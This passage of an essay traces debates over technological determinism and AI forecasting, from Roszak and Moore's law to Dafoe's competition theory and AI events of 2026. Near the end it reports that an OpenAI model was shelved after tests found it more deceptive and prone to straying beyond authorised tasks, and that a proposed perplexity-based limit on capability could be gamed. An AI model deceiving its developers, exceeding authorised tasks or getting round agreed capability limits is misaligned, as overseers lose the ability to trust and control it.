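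David Thornburg, a columnist for a home-computer magazine, agreed that some computer scientists had made grandiose claims. But in *Computers and Society* he accused Roszak of exaggerating as badly as they had, by attacking a whole field for the excesses of a few. Other reviews were favourable. Publishers Weekly called the attack "devastating". *Where, in this Age of Information, is the thinking?*, written for The Christian Science Monitor by a reviewer who had just spent dozens of hours on a new personal computer and intended to keep it, praised the attack as sane and articulate.

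### Whether the promises of the 1980s were premature

Roszak was right that AI researchers could not deliver what they promised. Companies soon stopped buying expert systems, the Fifth Generation project did not produce machines that reasoned like people, and in 1993 the Clinton administration dropped the plan for a missile shield in space.

Roszak was less accurate about what the researchers had promised. He told Drake that people in AI were presenting it as a proven fact that computers would be smarter than humans "within three or five years". Hardly anyone published a date for human-level AI at the time, and Hans Moravec's was decades away. The disputed Minsky quotation of 1970 does give a figure close to Roszak's. Public claims in the 1980s were mostly about products, such as programs that would match a specialist in one field.

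Roszak was also too dismissive of the home computer. According to Publishers Weekly, he called its use as an "information center" a chimera. By 2000 about half of American households had a computer, and most of those used it to go online. That year he conceded that people were looking things up, but wondered why intelligent adults grew ecstatic over a new way to order a pizza or find baseball scores. Toffler's forecast of the electronic cottage was decades early but not nonsense, since tens of millions of people began to work from home during the pandemic of 2020.

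### Whether machine thought is hopeless

Roszak told Drake that AI researchers had not produced a machine that could do everything a mind can do "because the project is a hopeless one". He said computers could process information, but that it was nonsense to think anyone could build this up into knowledge, interpretation, judgement or wisdom. Yet he also called the underlying hypothesis as sensible as anything in Plato or Descartes. He objected to people treating it as proven, but then treated its opposite as proven.

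AI's mathematical results in 2026 contradict Roszak's claim that computers cannot produce knowledge. On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settled the invariant subspace problem. Mathematicians had worked on the problem for decades. It asks whether every operation of a certain broad kind on a space with infinitely many dimensions must keep some smaller part of the space within itself, as a spinning globe keeps the points on its axis on that axis. Claude showed that the answer is no by constructing an operation that keeps no such part. A computer checked a formal version of the proof.

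A month earlier, AI had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the blogger djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as solved within six months, more than mathematicians had solved from 1992 to 2025. Only about a fifth of AI's results on the 300 most-discussed problems were counterexamples.

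Roszak had put scientific theories on the level above information, and a machine's proof that nobody had found in decades surely belongs there too. A defender could rightly say that the machine is still only processing symbols, but if "processing information" includes finding such proofs, it includes much of what Roszak thought only minds could do. Hubert Dreyfus is easier to defend because his main target was programs with explicit rules, whereas Roszak had ruled out machine thought of any kind.

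His doubts about judgement have held up better so far. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although they roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

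These are failures to see what matters, which is close to what Roszak meant by judgement. But "hopeless" means that no machine will ever manage it, and testing six models from one year cannot show that. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at one task, analysing a data centre. It is also unclear how anyone could test his deepest claim, that ideas have living meanings for people and produce convictions. For example, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is valid whether or not the machine that helped find it understood anything.

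### Whether interested people inflate forecasts

Roszak would have found plenty to be suspicious of in 2026. Jack Clark announced the singularity the same month his company, Anthropic, filed its prospectus to sell shares. Some leaders of AI companies also expect human-level AI much sooner than surveyed experts do.

But people's interests can also lead them to understate progress. Judging by METR's review, Anthropic may have done this in August when it described how much AI was speeding up its research. A company that wants investors to expect rapid progress may also want to report less of it to regulators and under its own safety rules. Readers therefore have to ask whether a speaker has more reason to overstate progress or to understate it, and the answer can differ between two statements by the same company.

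Nor do bold forecasts come only from people with something to sell. Neither Good nor Vinge had an AI company. Independent experts have also erred in the other direction, as they did about software tasks in the spring of 2026. Roszak gave a good reason to check a forecast against other evidence, but a motive for exaggerating doesn't reveal how large the exaggeration is, or whether there is one. (By the same test, readers should be a little wary of authors who sell books against computers.)

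### Whether people redesign tasks to suit machines

Roszak's fourth claim has held up best, and mathematics provides a clear example. On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the subject's most famous prize, objected to how AI companies were using famous problems as a benchmark. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Terence Tao and the other signatories accepted that AI could now solve major problems, but argued that solving them had only ever been a proxy for the real goal of understanding. A company can count solved problems but has no comparable way to measure understanding. If universities and funders start to judge mathematics by the number of problems solved, they will have reduced the subject in just the way Roszak described.

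Much of the evidence about AI has the same bias. METR's measurements at Anthropic, for example, covered well-specified tasks, which are the easiest to grade. Epoch AI found a 17-point difference between two models that its benchmark index rated about equal, so the index missed something that mattered in actual work.

But redesigning a task for machines doesn't always make it poorer. Before a computer can check a proof, someone has to write out every step in a formal language, including steps a human reader would accept without comment. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced that dozens of AI agents, directed by its staff, had done this in 24 days for the classification of finite simple groups, a proof of about 15,000 pages. The work exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. Mathematicians lost nothing, because they can still read the original papers for the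 ideas.

People can also take back part of a task from computers. Investigators partly blamed the stock market crash of October 1987 on automated selling, the kind of trading Roszak had complained about to Drake. American exchanges kept the computers but adopted rules that pause trading when prices fall too far, to give people time to think.

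## Whether computing developed on a course of its own

People can change how they use computers, as the stock exchanges did after 1987. It is harder to tell whether they could have developed computers in a different order or at a very different speed. If they could not, the autonomy thesis is right, and forecasters have good reason to extrapolate from past trends.

### Heilbroner's fixed sequence

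Heilbroner, an economist who had warned President Johnson about automation in 1964, argued in *Do Machines Make History?* (1967) that technologies at least develop in a fixed order. He thought that any society that develops machinery has to pass through the same stages, mastering hand mills before it can build steam mills and living with electricity before it can build nuclear power stations.

Heilbroner had three pieces of evidence. Inventors often make the same discovery at about the same time. Most inventions look like small steps in retrospect; nobody tried to extract power from the atom in 1700. Experts can say in general terms what technology will be capable of in 25 or even 50 years. His explanation was that engineers depend on what people already know and on what industry can make. James Watt struggled to fit a piston to its cylinder because hardly anyone could yet cast and bore iron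 accurately. A whole steam-powered industry needed many other trades to reach the same standard.

The early history of computing fits the point about simultaneous invention well. Between the late 1930s and 1945, Konrad Zuse in Berlin, John Atanasoff in Iowa, British codebreakers and a team in Philadelphia all built automatic calculating machines, mostly without knowing about one another. Jack Kilby at Texas Instruments and Robert Noyce at Fairchild Semiconductor invented the integrated circuit, or chip, within months of each other in 1958 and 1959. But Kilby and Noyce also had the same likely customer, the US military, which wanted small, reliable electronics. The government bought nearly all the chips made in the first years. Simultaneous invention can therefore come from shared demand as well as a shared stage of technology.

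Heilbroner cited Charles Babbage's mechanical calculator, which Babbage never finished, as a machine "born too soon". Later evidence weakened this example. In 1991 engineers at the Science Museum in London completed the calculating part of one of Babbage's designs, using parts no more precise than Victorian workshops could have made, and it worked. Babbage's quarrels with his engineer and his trouble with government funding probably did at least as much to stop him finishing as the limits of metalworking did. The order of inventions may be fixed even if their timing varies by decades, but forecasting a date requires predicting the timing. Heilbroner himself ruled out "future timetables of technical discovery".

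He listed other objections to his own case. Manufacturers in France and England had tried interchangeable parts, but the system took hold only in America, which had government support, expensive labour and no guild traditions. He also distrusted simple accounts of technology's social effects, such as the claim that the typewriter brought women into offices, since Japan had women office workers and hardly any typewriters. He settled for what William James had called "soft determinism". He thought the computer would bring more technicians and bureaucrats, but that nobody could say whether they would work for capitalists or communist officials.

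Heilbroner ultimately treated determinism as a feature of one period in history. Under capitalism, thousands of firms adopt new machines for their own reasons and no one is in charge of the result, so technology feels like an outside force. He expected the problem to last until the public had far more control over technology than it did in 1967. On this account, technology's autonomy is a political condition that people could in principle end.

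### Three meanings of determinism

The political scientist Bruce Bimber sorted out this kind of ambiguity in 1990. He found that writers used "technological determinism" for three different ideas:

- People judge everything by efficiency and productivity, so technology seems to set its own goals. (They could adopt other standards.)
- Technology has effects that nobody intended or can control.
- Given the present state of technology and the laws of nature, only one future course is possible, whatever people want.

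Bimber thought that only the last of these should be called technological determinism. Unintended effects show that people lack control, but not that the effects were inevitable. A car accident, for example, is unintended but could have been avoided. Heilbroner's sequence of stages comes close to the lawlike meaning, but his conclusion about capitalism is much closer to the meaning about efficiency.

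A forecaster who names a year for the singularity has to assume technological determinism in something like its lawlike sense. The best candidate for such a law in computing is Moore's law, which Ray Kurzweil treated as one stage in a longer trend.

### How steady Moore's law was

Gordon Moore, then at Fairchild, published the original forecast in 1965, using a graph with five points. His argument was mostly about cost. Putting more components on a chip spreads the cost of the silicon over more of them, but it also raises the chance that a flaw will ruin the chip. The cost per component therefore falls at first and then rises. Moore found that the number of components at which this cost was lowest had been doubling every year, and he projected that it would reach 65,000 by 1975, which proved quite accurate.

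Mollick (2006) argued that the law has looked accurate for so long partly because people kept changing it. In 1975 Moore lengthened the doubling time to two years, and many later writers used eighteen months. These versions are further apart than they sound:

| Doubling time | Growth over 40 years |
|---|---|
| 1 year | About 1 trillion times |
| 18 months | About 100 million times |
| 2 years | About 1 million times |

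People also changed what they counted. By the early 1980s they were mainly tracking memory chips, which hold more transistors than microprocessors because their layout is simple and repeating. Mollick concluded that Moore's law was really a series of laws, each suited to the industry of its time. This weakens the claim of forty years of precise prediction, but chipmakers did keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip roughly every two years from the mid-1970s into the 2010s, and that still needs explaining.

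### A forecast that firms planned to meet

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie thought that trends in technology last partly because people expect them to. His main example was the speed of supercomputers, which designers from the mid-1960s to the early 1980s expected to rise about tenfold every five years. In *Knowing Machines*, MacKenzie recounted that the designer of one supercomputer, the ETA10, decided that it had to be ten times as fast as its predecessor. An expert told him that better chips would make it about four times as fast, so he used several processors at once to get the remaining factor of 2.5.

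The expected rate also kept designers from aiming too high. A faster machine was riskier and more expensive to develop, and few customers paid more than $20 million. Designers who might have tried for a factor of thirty settled for ten. If expectations discourage both laziness and ambition, progress should follow a smooth curve, even though no physical law requires it.

MacKenzie accepted that the material world limits which trends people can keep going, and he did not claim that every prophecy fulfils itself. He did not work through the case of Moore's law, but he complained that economists and sociologists took it for a fact of nature and so had published almost nothing about its causes.

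According to Lécuyer's *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), Gordon Moore used Moore's law to sell chips and beat competitors. Intel, which he co-founded in 1968, could keep up the pace only if other companies developed the materials and manufacturing equipment in time, so Moore and his associates promoted the law throughout the industry. In the 1990s they helped set up national and then international roadmaps, shared plans that listed what each part of the manufacturing process would have to achieve by what year. IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore’s Law?* compares the law to legislation, because it gave companies a common target when they depended on one another but could not see one another's plans. Moore seems to have come to a similar view, calling the law "something that almost drove the semiconductor industry rather than just recording its progress" in a remark reprinted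 in Bits&Chips' *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*.

### Ceruzzi's reply, and how to test it

In 2005 the historian of computing Paul Ceruzzi defended a determinist reading in *Technology and Culture*, the journal that had published Heilbroner's essay. Chip density had grown at nearly the same pace through wars and recessions. If social choices had set that pace, those events should have changed it, and Ceruzzi thought that historians who dismissed determinism needed to explain the steady growth.

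Steady progress alone can't settle whether computing developed on a course of its own, because a shared timetable would also produce it. A chipmaker that expects its rivals to have the next generation ready in two years has reason to keep investing through a recession. But the two explanations imply different outcomes when there is no target, when a technology fails, and when the work gets harder.

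The number of components on a chip was already doubling every year before Moore published the trend in 1965, so firms can't have created that early growth by believing in Moore's law. The pace fell by half as the law became famous.

Moore's 1975 forecast is an even better test of whether expecting progress could produce it. He expected the fast pace to last until about 1980, because engineers were developing the charge-coupled device, a new kind of memory chip that could pack components very tightly. These memories failed because they were sensitive to natural background radiation. Mollick found that the slowdown then came almost at once, so chips had fewer components than Moore had predicted.

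Clock speeds are a similar case. For decades each generation of processors ran faster than the last, and companies planned for this to continue. The University of Minnesota's *Prof. Tom Misa at the Wilson Lecture Series* describes the "thermal wall" that Intel and its rival AMD hit around 2004, when faster chips produced too much heat. The companies put several processors on one chip instead. Ceruzzi's side can fairly point out that physical limits forced engineers to make this change.

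The evidence on effort favours MacKenzie, since keeping up the pace took the 18-fold rise in researchers that Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues measured. If chips had improved by a momentum of their own, rising difficulty should have slowed them down, but companies hired enough people to prevent that. Their own 1994 roadmap assumed a new generation of manufacturing every three years, but they soon moved to one every two years because each wanted to be ahead of the others.

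So physics made it possible to keep shrinking transistors, and companies decided how hard to pursue it. Neither fact alone explains the two-year doubling time. Misa (2019) likewise looked for a position between determinism and the view that society shapes technology, using Moore's law from 1975 to 2005 as his example.

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, asked on his blog The Technium whether the speed curve that misled G. Harry Stine had predicted Sputnik and the Moon landing because people believed in it or because it reflected something deep in technology. Either way, the curve stopped working after 1969. Once the Moon race ended, the American government cut its spending, and no other customer would pay for faster crewed rockets. Chipmakers, by contrast, had millions of customers and several strong competitors, which suggests that a trend lasts when no competitor can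 safely drop out.

### How competition can close off choices

In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe, who now works at Google DeepMind, turned this suggestion into a general theory, which he called military–economic adaptationism. People choose which technologies to develop and adopt, but societies that adopt a powerful technology tend to conquer, outproduce or outlast those that refuse it. After a century or two, technology therefore appears to have determined the outcome. Dafoe thought historians could be right to see people with interests and ideas making decisions at a small scale, and also right to see the same kinds of technology spreading almost everywhere at a larger one.

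*Allan Dafoe on why technology is unstoppable*, an interview from February 2025, uses Japan as an example. Its rulers had deliberately limited technology for centuries before an American commodore arrived with steam-powered warships in 1853. Within 15 years the old government had fallen, and Japan was hurrying to catch up. The example also shows the theory's limits, because Japan's policy lasted for generations while no stronger power was close enough to punish it.

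Competition can also push people onto a path that leaves them worse off. Dafoe mentioned farming, which probably made the typical person less healthy for thousands of years but could support larger populations than hunting. A simple game illustrates the logic: two rival companies each decide whether to hold back or race. The table gives the value of each outcome to one of them.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
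|---|---|---|
| Company holds back | 3 | 0 |
| Company races | 4 | 2 |

The company does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. The rival reasons the same way, so both race and get 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both held back. If they sign an agreement under which a company that races alone loses 2 points, racing alone earns 2 instead of 4. That is less than the 3 from holding back together, so neither gains by breaking the agreement. But the agreement works only if each company can tell when the other is racing.

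Some evidence supports the military half of the theory. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, argued that leaders speed up the adoption of new technology when they fear attack or coercion, and found that countries adopted it faster when power was spread among more states.

Dafoe's argument from competition is more modest than Vernor Vinge's and easier to defend. Vinge's argument required every government to foresee the race and stay in it. Dafoe's mechanism works even if most people refuse to adopt a technology, as long as they lose out by refusing. It applies only to technologies that give a real advantage over rivals, and it operates over decades or centuries, so it can't support a forecast as specific as Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030.

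For AI, Dafoe came closer to predicting dates. He pointed out that researchers understood the main method for training neural networks long before they had enough computing power to benefit from it. Once computing became cheap, any doctoral student could try the method, so someone was bound to notice how well it worked. He also called the scaling laws of AI, which relate a model's performance to its size and training, "our generation's Moore's law". If so, the scaling laws also depend on investment, and will hold for as long as companies can and will pay for larger models.

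### Talk of inevitability

Sam Altman wrote in 2021 that technical progress follows an exponential curve and would soon bring an "unstoppable" and "unimaginably great" future. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, made a similar case in *The Coming Wave* (2023). Fisher and Severini noticed that Suleyman sometimes treated exponential growth as a built-in property of technology and sometimes explained it by demand, costs and the incentives of company heads. The difference matters because governments can change incentives.

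Fisher and Severini argued that anyone who calls transformative AI inevitable has to be sure that non-biological intelligence is possible, that long-run history is a guide to the future, and that growth will stay exponential. They also criticised some of the sceptics' curves. Theodore Modis, for example, fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72 percent, but some 92 percent of Americans are now online. They concluded that the dispute was more about philosophies of history than about technical facts, and might never be fully settled.

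That conclusion was too strong even when they published it in January 2025, and events since then have weakened it further. They cited the economist Daron Acemoglu's argument that AI trained on human behaviour would not outperform humans, but the mathematical proofs of 2026 refuted that argument for at least one field.

Their warning about belief has held up better. If human-level AI does become inevitable, they wrote, the main reason will be that enough powerful competitors came to believe it was. MacKenzie had seen this happen with nuclear missiles. Some people thought more accurate missiles were dangerous because they made a first strike more tempting. But they assumed that no treaty could stop the improvement, so they did not oppose it, and their silence helped it continue.

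James O'Sullivan, a scholar of digital humanities, made the political version of this argument in "The Politics of Superintelligence" (December 2025). He argued that predictions of superintelligence, whether hopeful or frightening, give power to the few companies that claim they can build or contain it. They also draw attention away from present harms such as surveillance and poor working conditions. This extends Theodore Roszak's suspicion of vested interests to people who warn about AI as well as those who sell it. However, the fact that companies benefit from these predictions does not show that the predictions are false.

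Dafoe answered such critics that telling citizens they can stop anything they dislike may lead them to spend their effort where competition will cancel it out, when they could have achieved something elsewhere. He works for one of the competitors, which is a reason to check his argument but not to reject it. In an image used by the historian Alex Roland, whom Jedlička cites, inventors open a door and other people decide whether to go through it. Dafoe accepts the image but adds that military and economic rivals are pushing from behind. The strength of this pressure has to be judged case by case, and there were several cases in 2026.

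### Stops and delays in 2026

On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) recounted that OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. A June executive order had disclaimed any licensing requirement, but the government was in effect running a licensing system. It took leading models off the market without a treaty or a new law, which counts against the claim that nobody can stop a frontier AI model.

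However, Anthropic's models came back on 1 July, 19 days later. The order also concerned finished models, so it is much weaker evidence that a government could keep a company from developing its next model.

OpenAI chose to drop the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). The model had reportedly been more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI accepted a delay while its rivals kept releasing models, which a company in the simple game should not do. But it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the delay lasted weeks rather than years.

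Developers can also change what a model is good at. The Chinese company Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training of its Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The previous model had scored 33 percent, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the gain. This roughly fits soft determinism, in which developers have some choice about the details of a technology but little about its direction.

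Other evidence points to strong competitive pressure. In February Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause on its own if its models became too dangerous. In November Google DeepMind released its fourth model in seven weeks. That month Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that Anthropic and OpenAI both had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the strongest could be released safely. Some employees were debating whether to keep future models internal. That would keep dangerous models from the public without slowing the race, since a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

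On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that the laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026) reported that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. This is hard to reconcile with the future Altman called "unstoppable" in 2021. Making a proposal commits a company to little until others sign it, and a company near the front may gain from a rule that keeps every laboratory in its current position. Still, people who thought the course of AI was fixed would have no reason to propose limits on it.

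The agreement would need a measure that every party can check, as in the game. OpenAI suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, with lower values being better. A perplexity of ten means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely next words. Four days later Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) and offered to collaborate. But he warned that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Laboratories under such a limit would rely more on reinforcement learning, which improves a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task. They could then keep making models more capable without improving their perplexity, much as chipmakers after 2004 added processors instead of raising clock speeds.
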